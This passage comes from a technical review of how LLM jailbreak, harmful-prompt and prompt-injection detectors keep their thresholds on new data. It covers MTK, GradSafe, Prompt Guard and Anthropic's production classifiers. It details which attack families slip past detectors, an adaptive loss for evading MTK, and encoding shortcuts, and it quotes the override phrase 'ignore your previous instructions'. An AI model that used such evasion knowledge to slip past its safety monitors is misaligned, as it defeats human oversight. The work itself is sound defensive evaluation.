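The error in the main detector's threshold was much larger under a tight false-positive budget. Luo and colleagues applied the quantile rule with 500 safe prompts and a 1% budget. On BeaverTails the realised FPR was 1.2%, and on paraphrases and round-trip English the detection rate nearly matched the oracle's. On WildJailbreak the same threshold flagged only 0.2% of the safe prompts and 3% of the unsafe ones, while the oracle threshold caught 25% of the unsafe ones. The threshold was too strict for WildJailbreak, the opposite of the error in the example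 with normal curves. An operator who tracked only false alarms might have thought the detector had improved, because the false-positive rate was lower.

The oracle's detection rate of 25% is itself low. If the scores followed normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.985 would correspond to a detection rate of 77% at a 1% FPR, and an AUROC of 0.850 to 19%. By this rough estimate, the weaker ranking reduced detection more than the misplaced threshold did.

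Luo and colleagues also give a limit on how far the realised FPR of a quantile threshold can stray from the budget. It has two parts:

√(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*m*)) + *γ*

The first part is sampling error, which depends on the number of calibration prompts, *m*, and the confidence level, 1 − *δ*. With 500 prompts and 95% confidence, it is about 6 percentage points, which is too loose for a 1% budget. The second part, *γ*, is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of safe prompts flagged in the two sources. When the safe mean rises from 0 to 0.9 in the example, *γ* is 35 percentage points, although the actual increase at the chosen threshold is 18 percentage points.

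### Rescaling the scores

Platt scaling tries to turn scores back into probabilities. It takes the log-odds of each score, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on labelled prompts:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

Luo and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* on a held-out 30% sample of BeaverTails data and then applied the same formula to every test set.

| Test data | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
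|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.366 | 0.146 |
| Paraphrases | 0.203 | 0.065 |
| Chinese | 0.247 | 0.138 |
| French | 0.232 | 0.123 |
| English round trip | 0.041 | 0.171 |
| Base64 | 0.708 | 0.283 |

The rescaling preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change AUROC, and it affects decisions in the same way as moving the threshold. On WildJailbreak, it raised F1 from 0.559 to 0.667 without any WildJailbreak labels, compared with 0.678 for the oracle threshold. On other datasets where AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.86, the remaining gap to the oracle was at most 0.020.

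On the English round trip, rescaling quadrupled the calibration error because it shrank the log-odds too much. The recalibration slope is 1 when the log-odds are the right size, below 1 when they are too extreme and above 1 when they are not extreme enough. The slope on BeaverTails was 0.545, and the published values before and after rescaling imply that *a* was about 0.5, so the formula roughly halved every log-odds. This was about right for BeaverTails, but the round-trip scores had a slope of 0.761 and needed a smaller correction. Halving their log-odds raised the slope to 1.488.

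Calibration error fell on prompts written in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but the detector could not separate safe prompts from unsafe ones (AUROC 0.507). Moving all the scores closer to the overall share of unsafe prompts can reduce calibration error even when the scores carry no information about individual prompts.

### Changing both safe and unsafe prompts

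The encoding tests also show that changing only one class can produce a misleading result. Luo and colleagues used base64 and two simple ciphers, rot13 and Caesar, which replace each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet. When they encoded only the unsafe prompts, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, which on its own would suggest that the detector can recognise harmful requests in encoded text.

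They then tried character entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses different characters and involves no language model. It separated the encoded unsafe prompts from the plain safe ones with an AUROC of 0.997 to 1.000. On unencoded prompts, its AUROC was 0.513. When the researchers encoded the safe prompts too, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.51 for base64, 0.50 for rot13 and 0.52 for Caesar. Four other language models gave average AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.51. When only the unsafe prompts were encoded, the detector had mostly distinguished encoded text from plain text. A detector trained on such data could learn to flag the encoding, and would then also flag harmless encoded prompts.

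Ordinary phrasing can provide a similar cue. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of language models. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each unsafe prompt while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers caught over 98% of the original prompts but also flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of prompts from two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, the classifiers classified 83% to 100% of them as safe.

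A prompt's source can also reveal its label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers on 17 datasets, six of which contained only unsafe prompts and five only safe ones. For those eleven, identifying the dataset determines the label, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. A classifier using the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn.

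The AUROC of 0.912 comes from pooling the scores from all the held-out datasets, so it also depends on how unsafe prompts from one dataset rank against safe prompts from another. If all the scores for one dataset are too high, pooled AUROC can fall even though the ranking within each dataset is unchanged. The drop may therefore reflect both score shifts that a separate threshold for each dataset could correct and worse ranking within datasets.

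### Do thresholds fail before rankings?

In some studies, the threshold fails on new data even though the ranking holds up. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of one language model and transferred them to others. On XSTest, the best transferred classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.97. Yet a threshold set for a 5% FPR on safe prompts from a prompt-injection dataset flagged 31% of XSTest's dangerous-looking safe prompts. Classifiers trained directly on the target model flagged 27%, so most of the increase came from the change of prompts rather than the change of model. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold on half of XSTest's safe prompts, the FPR on the other half was about 5%, and the transferred classifiers still caught 81% of the unsafe prompts.

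Abbasi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a detector on four areas of agent activity and tested it on a fifth. AUROC remained between 0.90 and 0.96, but the threshold failed in different ways depending on the area. In medicine, coding and web browsing, the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%. The detector caught only 35% of hijacked sessions in banking and 62% in email, although the threshold was set to catch 80%.

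A larger change in the data reduced the ranking to about chance. Five detectors trained on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions, had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 when tested on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo. One detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so its sessions could be classified. Each category of session in AgentDrift had its own template wording, so a detector could separate the classes by wording without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

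Ranking also failed in the audit by Luo and colleagues. Two linear classifiers using the same attention measurements as XGBoost matched it on BeaverTails, with AUROCs near 0.98. Averaged over WildJailbreak, the paraphrases and the translations, their AUROCs fell to 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for XGBoost. The size of the drop also depended on the language model. Across five models, AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 on BeaverTails but 0.60 to 0.85 on WildJailbreak.

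On Japanese translations, XGBoost's AUROC was 0.228, meaning that safe prompts usually scored above unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the translation software, whose Japanese outputs resembled one another 2.4 times as much as the English prompts did. This similarity could explain why the scores bunched together, but not by itself why the ranking reversed.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold often doesn't show why a classifier failed. One classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on the model Gemma-3-27B was 99.4% accurate on prompts from its training sources. On new data, it flagged 10.2% of Dolly's safe prompts and none of HarmBench's unsafe ones. Raising the threshold cannot add detections, so no threshold with a false-positive rate of 10.2% or less on Dolly would catch a single HarmBench prompt. The ranking therefore failed at any false-positive rate an operator was likely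 to accept, although AUROC could still be as high as 0.90 if every HarmBench prompt scored just below the top tenth of Dolly prompts.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes safety classifiers that lost the ability to rank unsafe texts above safe ones, with no obvious sign of this in their scores. These classifiers read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of the results, a small random disturbance of the embeddings cut AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level, while average confidence fell by only 14%.

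The ranking, the meaning of the score and the threshold do not always fail in the same order. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of this. They trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of two models that accept images and text, then transferred them between two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate (FPR). From VSCBench to MSSBench, the actual FPR was between 1.7% and 13.6%. In the other direction, it was between 55% and 79.5%. AUROC was poor in both directions, between 0.48 and 0.67, so from VSCBench to MSSBench the ranking had largely failed even though the FPR stayed fairly close to its target.

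Zhang and colleagues then reset the thresholds using safe examples from the new benchmark. This brought every FPR to between 4.2% and 5.1%, partly because they measured it on the same examples they used to set the thresholds. Average detection rates were only 6.4% to 14.4%, compared with 5% for flagging at random. Oracle thresholds raised them to at most 14.8%, while classifiers trained on the new benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%. The reset would have seemed successful in a check that used only safe examples, because such a check can't measure detection.

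## Does a threshold set on curated prompts hold on real users' prompts, and which attacks does it still catch?

Detectors with thresholds set on curated prompts usually flag too many of real users' safe prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found this in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model. When they reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, the false alarm rate fell to about 5%, but the detectors also caught fewer attacks, and some kinds of attack almost always got through.

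### Five detectors and twelve kinds of attack

The study covered five detectors and four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors are model-internal. MTK uses a bank of 1,600 reference prompts. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how far a prompt's hidden states point in a direction linked to refusals. The fourth is a linear probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the hidden states of MTK's reference prompts at a single layer. The fifth, windowed perplexity, is a perplexity filter.

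The attacks came from twelve families, each grouping attacks made by the same method. SAA puts a harmful request into a template and adds a suffix meant to make the model comply. nanoGCG also uses suffixes. Zulu translates requests into Zulu, DrAttack breaks them into parts, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to refine the attack. Three families come from PAP, which rewrites requests persuasively. IJP contains jailbreaks found in the wild, and JailJudge is a ready-made set of jailbreak prompts.

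For each detector and model, Tehabsim and colleagues set one threshold on 200 Dolly prompts and another on about 1,000 safe prompts from ToxicChat. They then measured false alarms on 500 other prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat. They removed duplicates and any overlap between the calibration and test prompts, and left out Dolly prompts already in MTK's bank.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who designed MTK, reported in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that it detected 95% of suffix attacks against Llama-2 at a 5% false-positive rate. To check their set-up, Tehabsim and colleagues compared this figure with their own detection rate using the Dolly threshold, which was 92.9%.

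### From Dolly to real users

The table shows the false-positive rates on ToxicChat for thresholds set on Dolly with a 5% budget.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, the linear probe flagged between 15.2% and 25.6% of safe prompts, GradSafe between 9.6% and 28.6%, and windowed perplexity about 16% on every model. Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the budget on either dataset.

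Among several explanations, Tehabsim and colleagues considered chance, since a threshold based on 200 prompts has a sizeable sampling error. They calculated that chance could plausibly raise a measured rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher than that, even after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The two calibration sets also differed in size, with 200 prompts from Dolly and about 1,000 from ToxicChat. The researchers therefore set MTK's threshold again using samples of 200 ToxicChat prompts. The false-positive rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered, not only their number.

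Some of the false alarms may also have been correct detections, if WildChat's "safe" prompts included jailbreaks. Removing the prompts that contained explicit jailbreak markers made little difference, so a handful of obvious attacks was not the cause. Subtler attacks could remain, because WildChat's labels come from automatic classifiers.

Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. This suggests that real users' prompts share something that Dolly's prompts lack.

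Part of the problem is that two of the detectors use Dolly prompts as reference data. MTK's bank of 800 safe prompts includes 300 from Dolly, and the linear probe was trained on the same bank. Dolly prompts therefore tend to get low scores from these detectors, which produces a low threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't use Dolly as reference data, and their false-positive rates also exceeded the target. GradSafe on Mistral had the highest false-positive rate in the table.

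### The price of correcting the threshold

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Because the new thresholds were higher, the detectors caught fewer attacks. The next table gives the average detection rate over the twelve families with the Dolly threshold and then with the ToxicChat threshold.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
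|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.4% → 70.5% | 88.0% → 68.3% | 76.5% → 50.6% | 76.5% → 40.3% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% → 69.7% | 85.6% → 64.6% | 75.4% → 35.0% | 74.4% → 41.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 34.3% → 25.2% | 28.6% → 23.3% | 35.7% → 21.3% | 22.6% → 12.1% |

MTK's average fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. With the ToxicChat threshold, the average was 60.8% on Mistral and 55.4% on Vicuna.

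With GradSafe, the model with the larger false-positive overshoot also lost more detection when the threshold was corrected. On Llama-2, the Dolly threshold exceeded the false-positive budget by less than 3 percentage points, and correcting it lowered detection by 8 points. On Mistral, it exceeded the budget by 25 points, and correcting it lowered detection by 40. Much of the detection measured with the Dolly threshold had depended on allowing several times the intended false-positive rate.

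Detectors miss more attacks when the false-positive limit is stricter. With thresholds set on real users' prompts for a 1% false-positive rate, the best model-internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest average AUROC on Llama-3, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%.

These averages weight every family equally, so one PAP family with 19 prompts counts as much as SAA with 500. The three PAP families together make up a quarter of the average. An operator facing a different mix of attacks would get a different overall rate from the same detector.

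### High AUROC, almost no detection

The averages also hide large differences between families. The table gives MTK's AUROC and detection rate for six families, with the threshold set on ToxicChat for a 5% budget.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
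| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
| IJP | 0.981, 96.3% | 0.982, 93.8% | 0.985, 93.8% | 0.936, 72.5% |

On Llama-2, AUROC is slightly higher for SAA than for PAIR, but MTK caught only 11.4% of SAA prompts, compared with 76.8% of PAIR prompts. The attacks MTK misses also depend on the model. It missed almost all SAA prompts on Llama-3, but on Mistral it caught all of them and missed most AutoDAN prompts.

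On Llama-2, the AUROC for SAA is 0.942, which means that on average 5.8% of safe prompts score higher than an SAA prompt. A threshold that flags 5.4% of safe prompts can therefore be just above most of the SAA scores.

On Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold until the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, and detection of SAA jumped from 11.4% to 100%. False alarms rose from 27 to 38 among 500 safe test prompts. The original threshold had missed 443 of the 500 SAA prompts, all of which scored in the narrow band between the two thresholds. If the scores had followed normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant a detection rate of about 73% at the original threshold.

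The 11.4% detection rate therefore depends heavily on the sample of calibration prompts. A different sample could move the threshold into the band or below it, and the same detector would then seem to handle SAA well. The failure on Llama-3 is less sensitive to the sample. About 8% of safe prompts there score above an average SAA prompt, which puts the attacks further below the threshold, and MTK caught only one in 500.

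The SAA prompts released with MTK share one harmful request, so MTK might just have had trouble with that request. To check, Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different requests into the SAA templates, each with a suffix from the original attack. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so the suffixes caused most of the misses on those two models. On Vicuna, removing them raised detection only to 6.7%, so something else, perhaps the template, must have caused most of the misses there.

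The other detectors have similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 combinations of a model-internal detector and a language model, at least one attack family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. Leaving out SAA reduces the 11 combinations only to nine, and Zulu met these criteria in eight of the nine.

Some low detection rates do come from poor ranking. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of only 0.586 for SAA, so no threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate would have caught many of these attacks.

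Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, even with a 1% false-positive budget, because the suffixes are such improbable text. The more elaborate detectors did worst on these prompts. Windowed perplexity caught few attacks written in fluent prose, however, and its average detection rate over the twelve attack families was at most 25% with a 5% budget. An operator could run it alongside another detector, but the two would have to share the false-positive budget.

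### How MTK scores a prompt

The way MTK computes its score explains why it misses SAA. At each layer of the language model, MTK takes the hidden state of a new prompt's last token and sorts the 1,600 prompts in its bank, called anchors, by their distance from that state. It then finds the ten nearest safe anchors and averages their positions in the full list.

If the ten nearest anchors are all safe, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. Each unsafe anchor that comes closer pushes the safe ones behind it down the list. Tehabsim and colleagues write the average at layer ℓ as

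*r*ℓ = (*k* + 1)/2 + (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₖ)/*k*

Here *k* is the number of safe anchors used, normally ten, and *m*ⱼ is the number of unsafe anchors closer than the *j*-th nearest safe one. Suppose *k* = 3 and the nearest anchors are, in order, safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, safe. The safe anchors are in positions 1, 3 and 6, which average 3.33, and the formula gives the same result, 2 + (0 + 1 + 3)/3.

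Repeating this at every layer produces a list of numbers, the prompt's trajectory. An Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, then scores the trajectory. It repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one item from the rest; unusual items take fewer. MTK's forest is trained only on the trajectories of safe prompts, so a high score means a trajectory is unlike the ones it was trained on.

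Zhang and colleagues, who designed MTK, expected jailbreaks to stand out because they combine a harmful request with wording that gets the model to comply. In their tests, jailbreak prompts tended to lie near unsafe anchors in some layers and move towards safe ones in deeper layers. The method needs only ordinary safe prompts and plainly worded harmful requests, not examples of jailbreaks.

SAA prompts did not follow this pattern on Llama-2, Llama-3 or Vicuna. Tehabsim and colleagues found that these prompts had fewer unsafe anchors ahead of their nearest safe ones than safe prompts did, so they appeared at least as safe as real safe prompts under MTK. The formula cannot give a value below 5.5, and safe prompts already tend to have low values, so a prompt may have little room to stand out by having an unusually low value.

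On Mistral, SAA prompts had more unsafe anchors ahead, which fits the high detection rate there. MTK's released code also treats Mistral differently, comparing each prompt's hidden states with the anchors' hidden states from a neighbouring layer. The researchers kept this mismatch, which may have contributed to the different results.

### Changing the anchors

MTK could catch different attacks with a different bank if its score depends on which anchors lie nearby. Tehabsim and colleagues first repeated the evaluation with 50 random seeds, which determine MTK's random choices, including which prompts go into the bank. Average AUROC changed little, but SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The range was the same when they redrew only the bank and kept the test prompts and the forest fixed. In every draw, MTK caught less than 20% of at least one family with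 50 or more prompts.

The 100% for SAA on Mistral in the earlier table therefore came from a favourable draw of the bank. MTK's released code specifies one seed per model, and these seeds had the highest average AUROC of the runs for three models and the second highest for Llama-2. The researchers do not speculate about why, but results from those seeds are probably better than another bank would give. They also caution that differences between banks did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

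Tehabsim and colleagues replaced specific anchors to see which ones matter, since random redraws cannot show this. They took out 200 of the 600 unsafe anchors that came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. In one version, the control, they substituted 200 other prompts from the same dataset. In another, they used SAA-format prompts that were not in the test set. Each time, they retrained the forest and reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families. All figures are averages over three banks.

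| New anchors | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Ordinary unsafe prompts | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| SAA-shaped prompts | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the SAA-shaped anchors raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100%. The ordinary replacements had no effect on it, so the gain came from the new anchors' format and not from the loss of the old ones. Average detection of the other attack families fell by about 6 percentage points. Vicuna showed a similar pattern. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell by 4.6 points, but it fell slightly more with the ordinary replacements, so that drop can't be attributed to the SAA format.

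On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. The control accounts for only a small part of that drop. With shuffled and randomised variants of the SAA-shaped anchors, the average for the other families was 12.0% and 13.8% respectively, and MTK caught no SAA prompts with the randomised anchors.

These side effects may occur partly because the bank also affects the scores of safe prompts. If new unsafe anchors make some safe prompts' trajectories more unusual, the threshold has to rise to keep the false-positive rate at 5%, and the detector then misses attacks that scored just above the old threshold. The repair also requires examples of the attack, so MTK loses its advantage of working without jailbreak data.

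Even a few malformed anchors can affect AUROC. Three of the unsafe anchors for Llama-2 had formatting errors, and these often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 draws, banks with more of these malformed prompts tended to have a higher AUROC for SAA (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary unsafe prompts lowered the AUROC. The malformed prompts mainly affected the ranking and did not explain why MTK missed SAA at the 5% threshold.

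Zhang and colleagues also varied the bank, using different combinations of source datasets on Llama-2. AUROC averaged 0.88, and they concluded that MTK performed consistently. For SAA on Llama-3, they reported an AUROC of 0.938. An operator could not have told from either figure that detection of one family could be close to zero at the threshold in use.

### Other detectors, other attackers

Some of the detectors tested differed from their designers' versions. Tehabsim and colleagues adapted HiddenDetect and used GradSafe's official configuration only on Llama-2. MTK's designers also ran their main tests with ToxicChat prompts, using a threshold set on part of their validation data. The released code does not include that procedure, so the study's ToxicChat thresholds are the closest available substitute. All four language models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer and larger models might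 give different results.

The detection rates count attack prompts regardless of how the model would have answered, so detecting an attack does not necessarily prevent harm. When the researchers checked 40 replies that HarmBench's automatic grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Some of the attacks that MTK missed may likewise have achieved little.

The attacks themselves were published ones, and nobody had tuned them to evade the detectors. Zhang and colleagues tested MTK against a more capable opponent who knows the detector and has full access to the model. This attacker searches for a suffix that minimises

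(1 − *λ*) × jailbreak loss + *λ* × evasion loss

The first term is low when the model is likely to comply, the second is low when the prompt looks safe to the detector, and *λ* sets the balance between them. MTK's ranks change in jumps, so the attacker cannot optimise them directly. Instead, in the most closely targeted version, the evasion loss is low when hidden states are close to the safe anchors and far from the unsafe ones.

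MTK still caught 76% of these prompts on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. Four other detectors, each facing an attack designed against it, caught between 0% and 28%. But Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds on 200 Dolly prompts. In the later study, MTK with thresholds set this way flagged about a quarter of ToxicChat's safe prompts on the same two models. With a threshold that flags fewer of real users' safe prompts, MTK would probably also catch fewer of the adaptive attacks.

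An attacker who started from SAA might do better than the ones in these tests. The adaptive attacker tried to move prompts towards the safe anchors and away from the unsafe ones. On three of the four models, SAA prompts already had unusually few unsafe anchors nearby, although SAA was not designed to fool MTK.

### How often deployed classifiers flag real traffic

ToxicChat and WildChat are only stand-ins for the traffic of a current service. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published some figures from its own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that block requests and replies about weapons of mass destruction. A version trained to block information about chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on Claude's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused far more often.

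A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then measured how often it refused live production queries. A system with separate classifiers for prompts and replies refused 0.073% of these queries, while one that reads the reply together with the prompt refused 0.038%.

These thresholds were too strict for the new data, whereas the Dolly thresholds had been too lenient. Production traffic apparently contains fewer prompts that resemble weapons requests than WildChat does, which would fit the suspicion that WildChat's free, anonymous access attracted people who wanted prohibited content. The classifiers also cover a much narrower range of topics than a general jailbreak detector, which makes it easier to keep false alarms this rare.

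Cunningham and colleagues then built a two-stage system that uses less compute. A linear probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to flag the conversation. In a trial on production traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe's threshold could be lenient because crossing it led only to a second check, not a refusal.

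These are flag rates, not false-positive rates, because production traffic is unlabeled and some flags are correct. They still give an upper bound on the false-positive rate. If a system flags 0.05% of all queries and nearly all queries are safe, its false-positive rate is at most slightly above 0.05%. Flag rates don't show how many attacks the system misses.

The rates are much higher when a company chooses to block broadly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of them fires, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many prompts, so the rate per prompt may be far lower. If every session had 20 prompts and the flags were independent, flagging 0.26% of prompts would affect 5% of sessions.

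Anthropic intended many of these flags. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. The company calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier it added at the end of June, in response to a reported jailbreak, flagged harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

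How often the classifiers fire depends heavily on what people ask, so an average over all sessions is a poor guide to what a biologist or a security engineer will experience. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, in a general benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

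OpenAI has been less specific about its own safeguards. In *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers using its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the company says it expects them to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

Anthropic later reduced its biology classifier's false alarms by retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless biology content and used them to create new training data. In the company's tests, biology-related handovers to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not publish a detection rate with the announcement. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, September 2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity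 interventions per session.

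## What happens when a threshold is carried to a new kind of attack?

A new kind of attack can raise the miss rate without causing more false alarms. But new attacks often come in a new kind of text, such as an email instead of a chat message, and then the safe inputs change too. Researchers have tested this most directly on detectors of prompt injection, an attack that tries to replace the instructions a language model is supposed to follow.

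In a direct injection, the attacker types the new instruction into the prompt, for example "ignore your previous instructions". In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, a calendar entry or an email. If a user asks for a summary of the email, the model may follow the attacker's instruction instead.

### One threshold on five sets of prompts

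In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold by applying the quantile rule with a 1% budget to 399 safe prompts from deepset, a dataset of direct injections and ordinary prompts. The thresholds were 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one. They were this low because almost all of the safe prompts scored close to zero.

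Biswas then froze the thresholds and ran the detectors on five sets. One was deepset itself, and another mixed jailbreaks with ordinary prompts. Two came from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, and shared the same 778 safe emails and tables. The inserted text spreads scams or misinformation in the "harmful" set and changes the form of the answer in the "hijack" set, for example by demanding a translation or a cipher. The fifth set, NotInject, consists only of safe prompts, 339 in total, that contain words typical of injections.

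Each cell in the table gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Target set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (deepset) | 54.8%, 1.0% | 53.2%, 1.0% | 83.7%, 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6%, 1.3% | 1.0%, 16.6% | 8.3%, 19.6% |
| Indirect, harmful | 65.0%, 39.7% | 21.7%, 14.5% | 90.0%, 2.7% |
| Indirect, hijack | 69.3%, 39.7% | 69.3%, 14.5% | 96.7%, 2.7% |
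| NotInject | no attacks, 46.0% | no attacks, 19.2% | no attacks, 13.0% |

The miss rate ranges from 1% to 97%. Applying the threshold to new attacks does not explain all of the misses, because all three detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in deepset, the dataset used to set the threshold. All three did better on jailbreaks than on deepset, but the two Prompt Guard models did so partly by flagging far more safe prompts than the budget allowed.

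ProtectAI-v2 did worse than random flagging on hijack attacks. It caught 30.7% of the attacks but flagged 39.7% of the safe documents. The smaller Prompt Guard did little better than random, catching 3.3% of the attacks and flagging 2.7% of the safe documents.

Biswas passed the indirect injections to two small open models, which followed the inserted instruction 41% and 43% of the time. Attacks that the detectors had missed worked about as often as attacks they had caught. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard had missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked.

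### Changing the safe prompts behind the threshold

Biswas repeated the test with thresholds set on the safe prompts of the other datasets, always with a 1% budget. The table shows ProtectAI-v2's miss rates, with columns for the source of the safe prompts and rows for the attacks.

| Attacks | deepset | Jailbreak dataset | BIPIA documents | NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% | 55.9% | 82.5% | 95.4% |
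| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 14.1% | 58.1% | 94.7% |
| Indirect, harmful | 65.0% | 66.7% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Indirect, hijack | 69.3% | 74.7% | 99.3% | 100% |

The detector misses 13.6% of the jailbreaks when its threshold is set on deepset and 94.7% when it is set on NotInject. Many NotInject prompts score high, so a threshold that flags only about three of the 339 has to be near the top of the scale, above the scores of most jailbreaks. The detector's AUROC on the jailbreak dataset is 0.986 in both cases. A result such as "86% detection at a 1% false-positive rate" therefore means little unless readers know which safe prompts were used to set the threshold.

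For jailbreaks, the deepset threshold transferred almost perfectly. The oracle threshold, which Biswas set on the jailbreak dataset's own safe prompts, missed 14.1%.

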